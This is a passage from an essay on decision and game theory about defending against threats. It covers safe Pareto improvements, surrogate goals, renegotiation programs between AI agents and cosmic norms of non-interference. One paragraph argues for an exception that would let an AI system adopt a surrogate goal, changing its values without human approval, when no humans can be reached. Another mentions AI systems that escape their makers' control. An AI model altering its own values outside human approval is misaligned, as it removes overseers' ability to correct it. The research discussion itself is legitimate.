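It may be hard to prove that a commission treats a harmless outcome as if it were war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that this requires a clear view of how the representative makes decisions, which may be impossible when people with a stake in the result decide for themselves. They suggest a token game instead. The players first commit to act in a certain way for each combination of moves, then write their moves on paper and reveal them together. Anyone can check afterwards whether they kept their promises.

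In one example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both only announce claims, they get 2 each, and if both send navies, they get −10 each. With a token game, the countries can commit to lotteries over real actions that turn every payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

| Moves on paper | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the token game |
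|---|---|---|
| One navy, one announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Two announcements | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| Two navies | −10 each | −4 each |

Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change either side's incentives, so each country can keep believing that it would have won. The extra value comes from letting one country take the whole seaway, which is worth more than controlling part of it. But the −4 stands for an even chance of real war. Because the countries are now choosing for themselves, the outcome where both send navies must remain bad for them, or they would send navies more often.

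*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method by letting players also destroy some of their own winnings or pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods on 50,000 random two-player games for each number of options per player from three to nine. Token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods, with larger gains.

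### Renegotiating after bargaining fails

These results show that an SPI would make everyone better off, but not that each agent would choose to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines agents that act through computer programs able to read each other's code, and proposes renegotiation programs for them to use.

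1. The program has a default strategy, which it follows if the other program doesn't renegotiate.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise both follow their defaults.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. System A demands a 50 percent share whatever happens. System B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so the device goes off. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when the demands clash, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. The fight may still be terrible, but it is better for both than the device going off.

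DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that an agent expects to do no worse by adding renegotiation to its program if it is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This means that, when renegotiation doesn't succeed, other programs will treat it just as they would have treated its default program. The agent then gets the same result as before if the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes a different improvement, and does at least as well if their proposals match. They find the no-punishment assumption plausible, since there seems to be little reason to punish a program that doesn't treat you any differently. Because the argument shows only that renegotiating is no worse, they also assume that agents will renegotiate when they are otherwise indifferent.

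Agents might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose the Demand Game had another unarmed option that, if both countries chose it, let one of them annex the desert peacefully. That country would prefer an SPI that replaced war with annexation. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the other country could accept whatever improvement its rival wanted, since it would still avoid war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because an SPI can then shift gains from one player to the other.

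DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program announces a set of improvements it would accept, depending on the other's program. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Under similar beliefs, each agent gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. Suppose two people are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to both. Even if each insists on a favourite slot, both are guaranteed at least 1. The method can't always guarantee more, because an agent that offered the other side more than this minimum would give that side a reason to hold out.

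The guarantee is modest when the parties are dividing a resource, because each side's worst efficient outcome is that the other gets everything. In the button game, with Alice's demand fixed at $1,000, the efficient outcomes are that she makes no threat or that Bob pays. Bob gets at least $9,000 in these outcomes, and Alice gets at least $10,000. So if Bob refused, Alice would leave the button alone and he would burn $1,000. He would be no better off than if he had paid, and she would gain nothing from the threat.

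### Whether safer conflict leads to more of it

If Alice and Bob know about this arrangement in advance, they may bargain differently. Refusing would leave Bob no worse off than paying, so he'd have no reason to pay. Alice would lose nothing if a threat failed, so she would threaten anyone who might pay. SPIs are safe only if the parties keep bargaining as if conflict were as harmful to them as before.

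Surrogate goals have the same weakness. Bob loses nothing by his original goals when Alice makes a sphere, so he'd like to adopt the surrogate and then refuse every demand. If Alice expects this, she'll go back to threatening his money.

This can happen even if nobody intends it. Owners who see that conflict now does them less harm may come to favour AI agents that bargain more aggressively, and owners who don't may lose out to those who do. One remedy is to pay representatives according to the altered payoffs. For example, Bob's lawyer might lose as much of her fee when Alice makes a sphere as she would have lost if Alice had pressed the button. She would then have no reason to take more risks, but Bob could still choose a more aggressive lawyer.

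The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying two conditions that might reassure the other side. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't joined the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that hopes the other side will join might demand 60 percent either way, but it would have demanded 50 percent had it known the other side wouldn't join. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. If the other side stays out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

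Another approach is to prevent the damage from conflict while keeping conflict equally bad for the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose using an outside bettor. In their version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each driver, and every other outcome is worth 6 to the two of them combined. The drivers agree that if both choose to go straight, they will take one of the outcomes worth 6 instead of crashing and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance, and the drivers share the price. If each driver chooses to go straight one time in six, the right is worth two-thirds of a unit. Going straight is as risky for each driver as before, so neither is more willing to do it.

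This method assumes that players can always afford the payment. Bob could perhaps pay an outsider $10,000 instead of losing it when Alice presses her button. But a target that considers the threatened suffering worse than losing everything it owns cannot make a payment it would consider equally bad.

Even if an SPI is better than an agent's default strategy, a third strategy might be better than both. The Center on Long-Term Risk attributes this objection, the "justification gap", to Oesterheld. Suppose Bob would by default pay most threateners. A surrogate goal improves on that, but refusing everyone might be better still. One answer is for Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first and then decide, as someone who really hates spheres, whether to refuse. Another is to look for improvements that work with any strategy. Renegotiation programs are meant to do this, since an agent can use its preferred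 strategy as the default.

### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without outside help, but its agenda focuses on ways that early mistakes could prevent them. Developers might, for example, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This sounds prudent, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. The center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, and says that most models reason poorly about the subject even when given a lot of background. (Experiments that give language models surrogate goals are a separate matter.)

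The theory also has gaps. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents cannot influence each other's commitments, and that each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. The center says that the program behind their minimum guarantee needs reworking. The program offers its fallback unconditionally, so the other side can bargain harder at little risk.

A target that wants both a surrogate goal and a refusal policy should probably adopt the surrogate first. A refusal policy hurts threateners, so they might try to discourage others by punishing a target that adopts one. Baumann points out that a surrogate already in place could absorb this punishment. Making other bargaining commitments first is also risky, because a target that expects a surrogate to protect it later has little reason to be careful about them. But designing a good surrogate and convincing others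 of it takes time, and in a commitment race, threateners could use that time to commit themselves.

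## Arguments that civilisations would adopt a norm of non-interference

A target can adopt a refusal policy or a surrogate goal on its own, but a noninterventionist norm works only if others share it. Pressing Alice's button would break such a norm, because it would destroy Bob's money without his consent.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, suggests two versions of the rule for civilisations in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). Aliens should get our consent in some fashion before visiting Earth. Civilisations that can never reach us should get it before spreading copies of themselves, or their ideas, into our part of the universe. (They could do this without travelling if somebody here worked out what they wanted and built it for them.)

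A rule of non-interference is a norm only if civilisations follow it partly because they expect others to. If a powerful civilisation forces weaker ones to stay in their own territory, that is domination rather than a norm. A civilisation that stays in its own territory because its neighbours don't interest it isn't following a norm either, and may change its mind. This definition leaves open whether anyone could enforce the rule and whether it would cover suffering that a threatener creates on its own territory.

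### Three routes to a shared rule

Civilisations can share a norm only if there are others to share it with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whichever beings' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might be advanced civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, the creators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Astronomical observations suggest that the universe is immense and possibly infinite, so it probably contains other civilisations. But Bostrom thinks it far from certain that any of them are in the part we can observe, so we may never be able to exchange signals with them.

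Civilisations that do meet could develop norms as people do, through repeated dealings in which each behaves well so that the others will too. Distance makes this harder. If two civilisations are 1,000 light years apart, retaliation can't arrive until at least 2,000 years after an attack sets out. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that one of them collapses, there is only about a 14 percent chance that both will still exist when the retaliation arrives, so the threat may not deter anyone. Each can also check the other's conduct only near their shared border, and if one is much stronger, it has little need to bargain.

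Civilisations might also influence one another without meeting. Bostrom describes how a civilisation could base its actions in its own region on how it predicts others will behave in theirs. Suppose one civilisation loves whales, and another, far away, breeds them only if it predicts that the first leaves its neighbours alone. The first never sees the whales, but if it can work out that the other has this policy, it has a reason not to interfere. This kind of influence probably takes fewer resources than conquest, though the distant civilisation could equally adopt a policy of tormenting whales, which would be an acausal threat. A young civilisation may also expect to come within reach of others later, for instance by building a superintelligence that joins the host, and may want a record of non-interference by then.

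The most speculative argument is that civilisations could arrive at the same rule purely by reasoning about one another, without offering or withholding anything. Each would work out which rule the others were likely to choose and follow it, expecting them to do the same.

Civilisations would agree on a norm more easily if their values converged. Bostrom suggests that this might happen among societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves. For all anyone knows, even AI systems that escape their makers' control would mostly go wrong in similar ways. Human societies haven't converged so far, but Bostrom doesn't consider this strong evidence against convergence, because their technology is about to change so much. Civilisations with different values might still favour a common rule, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

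### Agreement by argument

Stories about acausal trade usually rely on simulation. A civilisation that cares about animals simulates one that cares about paperclips, to see whether it will look after animals in return for paperclips. But the second civilisation decides by simulating the first, so the first has to simulate itself being simulated, and so on without end.

Critch argues that civilisations need fewer resources to reach agreement by reasoning about each other than by simulating each other. Nobody needs to run a program that counts up from zero in twos to know that it will never print 501. Similarly, a civilisation might prove something about how another will behave without reproducing its history.

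This still seems circular if each will cooperate only once it knows that the other will. Payor's lemma, a result in logic named after James Payor, offers a way to avoid the circularity. Critch explains it without symbols in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Call a group trustworthy if a proof that everyone in it will cooperate would lead everyone to cooperate. Not every group is trustworthy, because some members might see such a proof and take advantage of the rest. Suppose that the members' policy is instead to cooperate if they can prove that the group is trustworthy. The lemma says that if this is provably their policy, they will all cooperate.

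In symbols, let x mean "everyone cooperates", □ mean "there is a proof that", and ⊢ mark a theorem. The lemma is then:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six steps.

1. If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy, since a proof of cooperation would not make anyone stop.
2. So if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, there is also a proof that the group is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, everyone cooperates.
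4. Together, steps 2 and 3 mean that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone cooperates. In other words, the group is trustworthy.
5. The first four steps are themselves a proof that the group is trustworthy.
6. By step 3, everyone therefore cooperates.

No one has to go first or simulate anyone else. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) applies the lemma to groups of artificial agents, with proofs about a third as long as earlier proofs based on Löb's theorem.

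Civilisations that have never met are in a much worse position than these agents, because the lemma requires a proof of the others' policy and they can only assign probabilities to it. As *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out, cooperation based on Löb's theorem copes badly with uncertainty and can fail if two agents use slightly different logical systems. Payor's lemma looks more promising, but the essay leaves open how to turn it into a general method for making decisions. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a probabilistic version, but from assumptions its author had not yet found convincing.

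A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* doubts that logical proof is the right model, because searching for proofs is impractical and nobody knows how to extend these results far beyond simple games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer still expects there to be another mathematical argument for cooperating with distant strangers.

The lemma also works for any x. A group could use it to agree to stay out of one another's domains or to cover every planet with statues, so a case for non-interference needs a reason why civilisations would choose that rule.

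### From bargains to norms

Critch next argues that a civilisation should ask what civilisations in general value and provide that, so that many of them reward it at once. It shouldn't look for one particular stranger to bargain with, since that stranger might treat it badly. It can also help decide what civilisations all value or tolerate, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do when they impose embargoes. Critch thinks people have long done something like this in moral philosophy, when they ask whether a rule would win the support of others asking the same question.

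One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could combine their values into one goal and pursue it together. Critch replied that they would need norms even to do that, because they would have to agree how to weigh one another's values and what to do about a member that exaggerated its preferences to get a bigger share. The commenter also worried that most members of this cosmic society might be AI systems that other civilisations had created by accident, which would make its norms even harder to predict.

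### Cooperating with those who think alike

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld proposed another argument for respecting strangers' values, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It doesn't require proofs, and it starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. The copy will choose whatever you choose, so under evidential or functional decision theory you should cooperate. (Under causal decision theory you should defect, because your choice has no effect on the copy's.) If the other player only resembles you, the case for cooperating is weaker but doesn't disappear. A large enough universe will contain many civilisations that reason somewhat as you do but want different things. Helping them when you give up little by doing so gives you evidence that they are doing the same for you.

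Suppose there are a million civilisations, and 10,000 of them, including yours, share your values. Each can either spend $1 on its own values or produce $3 worth of benefits spread evenly over the values of all million. Whichever you choose, each civilisation that shares your values becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same, and each of the others becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to. Spending the $1 on your own values then brings them about $21 on average, while producing the shared benefits brings them about $30. Nearly all of the $30 comes from civilisations with other values.

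The conclusion depends on invented numbers. Cooperation stops being worthwhile if your link with civilisations that have different values is less than about a third as strong as your link with those that share your values. Even researchers who favour the argument disagree about how strong such links are.

If most civilisations want to be left alone, that is a reason to leave them alone. But this argument supports respecting what civilisations value, which is different from respecting their domains. If many of them hate suffering, a cooperative civilisation might want to stop it on another civilisation's planet. The argument also gives no reason for restraint to a threatener that reasons differently from its targets or follows causal decision theory.

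### Why the rule might be about boundaries

Critch defines a boundary as anything that roughly separates what happens on one side from what happens on the other, such as a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Most people consider "get my consent before entering my home" a deeper rule than "keep up with each season's fashions", and Critch thinks this is because the first concerns a boundary. Beings of any kind need boundaries to exist and function. Boundaries are also easy to notice, so anyone who thinks of a rule protecting them can expect others to think of it too.

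The reviewer found this plausible but far from clear, and said Critch had offered little compelling mathematics to support it. Human moral philosophy probably reflects peculiarities of our species and planet, while norms across the universe may depend on facts we don't know. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, in which case there would be a norm against them that we knew nothing about.

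Critch returned to the question in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), with an argument based on another of Schelling's ideas. If you had to meet someone in Paris tomorrow but hadn't agreed on a time or place and couldn't contact each other, you would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because you would expect the other person to expect that. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. If ten strangers also had to guess the same place, you should be more confident in your guess, because the most popular answer in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice.

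Critch imagines putting a moral question to members of every kind of civilisation. Each must answer "good" or "bad" without consulting the others, and all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls the answer most of them would give the cosmic Schelling answer. The main example is stealing, which Critch defines as taking resources from within another agent's boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument has five steps.

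1. Any group that makes plans needs to be able to rely on its resources, and theft makes this harder. It is therefore easy to see how a civilisation could thrive with a norm that stealing is bad.
2. It is hard to imagine one thriving with a norm that stealing is good, because everyone would have to spend so much on guarding their things.
3. Very different minds could easily notice this contrast.
4. Each would expect the others to notice it, and so would expect "bad" to be the common answer.
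5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

The same reasoning applies at every scale, from individuals to groups of civilisations. Critch thinks that norms that help larger and larger groups survive will have more followers. He is "pretty sure" that the cosmic Schelling answer also condemns threatening another civilisation to get its resources.

But the obvious choice depends on who is choosing. A Parisian reader would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame. When this reader asked Google's Gemini, the answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Civilisations from different planets would have far less in common than tourists and Parisians.

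A commenter on the essay objected that a civilisation that happily steals from outsiders would find Critch's question unnatural. It would split the question into one about insiders and one about outsiders, and expect everyone to agree that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answered that theft between groups is just theft at the next scale up, where the groups belong to a larger system that can flourish through trade or perish through conflict. But he suspected that if the question were whether it is better to steal from insiders or outsiders, the answer might be outsiders.

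His reply is convincing for neighbours whose conflicts could ruin them both, but much less so for civilisations that never meet, since they don't form a system that could flourish or perish. Another commenter pointed out that Critch had given no argument against stealing from civilisations with no causal connection to one's own. Critch expected the difference between connected and unconnected civilisations to turn out not to matter morally. The commenter asked whether anything favours the survival of civilisations that think so. Selection fairly clearly favours norms against stealing from neighbours, but it is hard to see how it would favour norms against stealing from civilisations beyond reach.

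Wei Dai doubted that every civilisation would consider stealing an important concept. When Dai programs with AI agents, he constantly shuts down ones that have gone wrong and takes back their resources. A civilisation might consist of agents like these, all serving one superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or coerced mergers. Such a civilisation might consider stealing good, because asking permission wastes resources, or might never consider the question. Critch said he had arrived at stealing by studying how agents persist over time, not by starting from what humans care about. He noticed that an agent's persistence depends on others respecting its boundaries, then looked for a word for taking things across one.

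Even if Critch is right about the answer, civilisations might not act on it, and a threatener could accept his whole argument and still make threats. He distinguishes between recognising a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it, and says that people can recognise a norm that hardly anyone follows. He had known communities where everybody would have given "premarital sex is bad" as the expected answer, though most people were having premarital sex. One commenter suggested that if you asked whether to follow the cosmic Schelling answer or your own conscience, the cosmic Schelling answer would be to follow your conscience.

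### Which civilisations would go along

The usual reason to leave others alone is to be left alone in return, and this reason is weaker for those with little to fear. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* added that powerful civilisations might not count us among the "others" whose boundaries matter. They might consider humans too primitive, or decide that we have already forfeited our claim to respect by how we treat animals.

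Critch suggests that even the powerful might want a kind of insurance in case they become powerless. Suppose a civilisation could gain 1 percent more resources by exploiting its weaker neighbours, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a stronger civilisation will one day be able to take everything it has. Restraint is then worthwhile only if it makes the stronger civilisation at least 10 percentage points more likely to show restraint too. This might be realistic if the stronger civilisation will know how the first one behaved. Otherwise, restraint can help only if the two happen to reason alike.

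Many civilisations might not adopt such a norm. Some would expand wherever they could. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that even if most of a civilisation opposes expansion, a small faction could launch it once doing so takes few enough resources. Other civilisations might expand just to keep resources from rivals. Some might hide for fear that anyone they met would attack, as the dark forest hypothesis proposes. Others might lie dormant for billions of years, guarding their resources until a colder universe made computing more efficient. Some might not care what happened elsewhere.

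Hidden, dormant and indifferent civilisations would mostly leave others alone, but not because of a norm, and they would do little to uphold one. The closest thing to a principled rule of non-interference comes from John Smart, who proposed in 2012 that advanced civilisations withdraw into ever smaller and denser environments, a little like black holes. They would avoid sending messages to younger civilisations, because messages would make them develop too much alike and destroy valuable diversity. If Smart is right, non-interference could be very common, but his picture of how civilisations develop is highly speculative.

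Bostrom's case for following cosmic norms is less specific, but still depends on five assumptions. Other civilisations must be rational in something like our sense, able to coordinate on a huge scale, and have stable preferences about what happens far away. Those preferences must give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. Even the first is doubtful. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent but haven't developed anything like human technology, and alien minds could be well adapted to their surroundings without any concept of a norm.

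The shared norms might not require non-interference. Bostrom tentatively describes a "good cosmic citizen" as cooperative, respectful of others' preferences and modest about pushing its own. The norms might give such a citizen something like a protected domain by letting it use some of its resources as it liked, but it would not decide for itself how much that was or how much say it had in making the rules. Votes might be allotted per civilisation, or according to energy supply, age or power, and Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us.

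The host might also care deeply about what happens in regions it doesn't control. Bostrom compares it to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed this, but refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. They still want to influence the child's life, just not by that method. Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build a superintelligence that follows its norms. In the extreme case, this superintelligence would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. A civilisation that accepted such norms would let the wishes of stronger civilisations influence what happens in its own domain.

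## Whether a norm of non-interference could stop threats

Suppose civilisations do come to share a norm of non-interference, despite these doubts. Whether it stops threats depends on whom it restrains. It might be a no-coercion rule, which restrains threateners by forbidding anyone to harm what others value in order to influence them. Or it might be a hands-off rule, which restrains targets by forbidding anyone to act on what happens in another's domain, however bad it is.

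Alice might threaten to mistreat animals on her own land unless Bob pays her. The no-coercion rule forbids this threat. The hands-off rule lets Alice do as she likes but forbids Bob from paying, so if she expects him to obey the rule, she gains nothing by mistreating the animals.

The hands-off rule is in effect a refusal policy for suffering outside one's own domain, and it has two advantages over an ordinary refusal policy. Bob doesn't have to work out whether Alice is making a threat, giving a warning or acting for her own reasons, because he ignores what happens on her land. His refusal is also easier to believe, because Alice can see that he has left much other suffering alone. A target who spends heavily on relieving suffering abroad, by contrast, shows everyone what would influence him. The rule doesn't help against Alice's button, because the button destroys Bob's own money.

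To stop threats, the norm would also have to forbid more than a norm of non-interference normally does. Such a norm rules out acting on Alice's domain without her consent, but Alice consents to being paid. To remove her leverage, the norm must stop Bob from buying better treatment for anyone in her domain. That would also rule out beneficial purchases, which Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, see as a significant cause for optimism about a future with many moral views. If most people care little about digital minds but could cheaply treat them better, a minority who do care could pay them to. But sellers who know there is a buyer have a reason to start out cruel. Bob could pay only for improvements on what a seller would otherwise have done, but then he needs the same baseline that made threats hard to define.

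### Victims inside the threatener's own borders

A purely territorial norm of non-interference would protect a threatener who creates suffering minds on its own computers, in its own territory. The threatener crosses no border and so does not break the norm, but a target that sends ships to free the victims does. The norm might also make threats of suffering more common, because a threatener who could no longer attack its neighbours' property would have a reason to create victims at home instead.

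The rule could be worded to cover this case, but each wording has its own cost.

| What the rule forbids | Alice destroys Bob's money | Alice torments minds at home to influence Bob | Alice torments minds at home for her own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on another's domain without consent | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Causing suffering anywhere | Allowed, unless Bob suffers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
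| Harming what others value, anywhere, in order to influence them | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The idea of boundaries in *Acausal normalcy* could perhaps be extended to a ban on causing suffering anywhere. If a mind has a boundary just as a country does, tormenting it without its consent violates that boundary wherever it happens. But such a ban would give outsiders grounds to inspect every farm and computer in the universe, which is close to the opposite of non-interference. Civilisations that don't mind suffering would also have little reason to accept the ban.

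The last wording in the table fits the problem best, but it depends on Alice's motive. The test suggested earlier was whether she would have done the same thing if nobody could offer her anything to stop, and she has a strong incentive to lie about that. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) lists ways in which a civilisation might create suffering minds without trying to influence anyone. It might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, rehearse battles in fine detail, or run useful algorithms that happen to resemble the pain programs in our brains. Alice could claim any of these as her purpose. She also doesn't need to make a demand, because she can let Bob find out about the minds and wait for him to make an offer.

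A threat works only if the target hears about it, while someone running the same minds for research has no particular reason to tell the target. But telling the target is only weak evidence of a threat, since researchers also publish their work.

Uncertainty about motive also makes it harder for punishers to act together. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) observe that many norms depend on categories instead of amounts. The norm against chemical weapons, for example, depends on the type of weapon used, regardless of how many people it kills. When a government uses gas, other governments can see this and can expect one another to have seen it. If punishment depends on Alice's motive, one observer may be 60 percent sure that she is making a threat but suspect that the others are only 40 percent sure. Each observer may then hold back for fear of acting alone.

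The norm would be clearer if it forbade anyone to accept anything in return for reducing suffering in their own domain. Enforcers could then look for such exchanges without having to guess at motives. But the norm would also rule out honest moral trade, and the parties could disguise their exchanges.

In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that legal systems already prohibit extortion and blackmail, and that most recognise duress, where someone signs a contract because they have no reasonable alternative. But no legal system has drawn the line in a way that rules out threats like Alice's, which suggests to them that it may be very hard to draw objectively. They also doubt that everyone would agree to a system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. A civilisation that cares about nothing its neighbours could easily harm would give up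 a possible source of income from threats and get no protection in return.

### Whether penalties would deter

Even a well-worded rule needs enforcement. Suppose that Alice would gain $1,000 from a threat, that the penalty is $5,000, and that the chance of detection is 50 percent. If punishment were immediate, she would lose $2,500 on average, which is more than she would gain, so she would be deterred.

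But the long delays between civilisations make a penalty count for less. Let w be the weight Alice gives to the delayed penalty, compared with an immediate one. The norm deters her if

0.5 × w × $5,000 > $1,000, which is the same as w > 0.4.

The penalty must therefore keep more than 40 percent of its weight. If it loses a thousandth of its weight each year, it falls to 40 percent after about 916 years. The news and the punishment each have to cross the distance, so the punisher can be at most about 458 light years away.

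| Distance to the punisher | Shortest possible delay | Weight left | Penalty needed to deter Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 200 years | 82% | $2,400 |
| 458 light years | 916 years | 40% | $5,000 |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 14% | $14,800 |
| 5,000 light years | 10,000 years | 0.005% | $44 million |

If the penalty loses 1 percent of its weight each year, the limit for a $5,000 penalty shrinks from 458 light years to about 46.

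Refusal policies would make the norm easier to enforce. Alice can expect to gain $1,000 only if Bob is certain to pay. If he refuses half the time, and carrying out the threat then costs her $500, she gains $250 on average. The penalty would then need to keep only 10 percent of its weight to deter her, so the punisher could be 1,150 light years away.

The calculation so far assumes that someone will punish Alice whenever she is found out. Suppose instead that ten neighbours could impose the penalty for a total of $1,000, and that deterring future threats is worth $300 to each of them. Together they would gain $3,000, but a neighbour who acted alone would spend $1,000 to gain $300, so each would rather leave it to the others. If this reduces the chance of punishment after detection to 60 percent, the penalty has to keep two-thirds of its weight to deter her, and the limit falls from 458 light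 years to about 200.

A standard solution in game theory is to punish those who fail to punish. Neighbours then join in because they would otherwise become targets. But a distant civilisation would have to learn first that Alice made a threat and then that her neighbours did nothing, which adds to the delay. The method can also sustain almost any norm, including terrible ones.

Penalties don't deter a threatener that is stronger than all its neighbours combined, because they can't enforce them, or one that is very poor, because it has too little to lose. If Alice starts with $500 and gains $1,000 from a threat, a 50 percent chance of losing all $1,500 costs her $750 on average, which is less than she gained. Enforcers could threaten her with something worse than poverty, but threatening to make her suffer would add to the harm that the norm is supposed to prevent.

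Much also depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013) draws on the history of nuclear deterrence to argue that at least some scenarios of alien attack are exaggerated. Nautilus magazine's coverage of this work mentions that neighbouring civilisations might see an act of aggression and join the battle. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* considers two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy, and expresses the hope that the defender has the advantage, because violence would then not be worthwhile.

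If defence is much easier than attack, a norm against invasion would be easier to uphold, but a norm against threats of suffering would be harder to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns that the rest of the universe may then be powerless to punish a civilisation that creates astronomical suffering, or even to stop it. The risk from any one star system may be tiny, but there could be a vast number of settled systems, slowly drifting away from the values of the civilisation that founded them. The essay proposes sending a watchman with every probe, so that each new domain has an enforcer inside it before anybody can fortify it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mostly consider bargains struck before space is widely settled, and they expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad. An agreement of this kind might therefore bind everyone who sets out from the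 same place, but it wouldn't bind civilisations that began elsewhere.

### When refusal and enforcement conflict

A penalty is itself a threat, since the enforcers announce that they will harm Alice, and to some extent themselves, unless she does what they want. If she has a policy of ignoring all threats, she will ignore this one too. She can then keep extorting Bob, and the enforcers can either impose a penalty that leaves everyone worse off or let her continue.

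Committing to refuse all threats can protect someone from being threatened, but it also means that penalties won't deter them from threatening others. This wouldn't matter if everybody refused, because there would be no point in making threats. But if only some people refuse, they can extort those who give in.

Some measures would still work on Alice because they aren't threats. Miotto, in *Don't Feel Threatened by Law*, argues that legal systems rarely satisfy a necessary condition for making conditional threats. Whether or not that is true, civilisations might stop trading with Alice simply because they don't want to finance her next threat. They would do so even if they had no hope of changing her behaviour, so their announcement is a warning, which a refuser has reason to heed. But this limits the penalty to what others would want to do anyway. If losing her trading partners costs Alice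 $1,500, a 50 percent chance of losing them costs her $750 on average, and the threat is still worth making. To deter her, more than $2,000 worth of trade would have to be at stake, even with no delay.

The other option is to exempt rightful punishment from the refusal policy. Finkelstein (1999) gives a moral reason for treating punishment differently in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, arguing that the wrongness of an act can justify threatening a harm that it would be wrong to inflict simply to prevent the act. If the threat fails, carrying it out may sometimes become permissible too. Bob could adopt a similar principle and give way only to penalties for wrongs he has committed.

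Extortionists would then present their demands as penalties. Alice might say that Bob's radio broadcasts entered her domain without her consent, and that she will press her button unless he pays $1,000 in damages. By the earlier break-even formula, the claim is worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of fooling him. If inflicting the harm costs her only $10, that threshold falls to about one in a hundred. An exemption is therefore safe only if Bob can spot nearly all false claims when the harm costs little to inflict, as may be the case with suffering.

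Bob could make false claims less profitable by obeying orders to stop an activity but never handing anything over. Alice would then get no money by pretending to punish him. She might still order him to stop a harmless activity, such as settling planets she wants for herself. Enforcers who can't collect anything also have to bear the whole cost of enforcement, which gives them another reason to leave it to others.

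A neutral judge might help if both sides accepted the same standard. But DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to adopt procedures so similar that they agree on which demands are fair. Two honest civilisations could then each punish the other as a bully, like Kokotajlo's two AI systems.

A civilisation that obeys the hands-off rule also can't punish others for what they do in their own domains. If every civilisation obeyed the rule, punishment would be unnecessary, since no threatener could gain by tormenting minds in its own domain. But if one compassionate civilisation kept intervening, threateners would focus on it, and its neighbours would feel bound not to intervene. The neighbours could make an exception for punishing coercion, but they would then have to judge motives again.

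### What leaving others alone would cost

So far the norm of non-interference looks like the better defence, since it needs no enforcers and no judgements about motive. But it also rules out intervening to help those who are suffering for reasons unrelated to threats.

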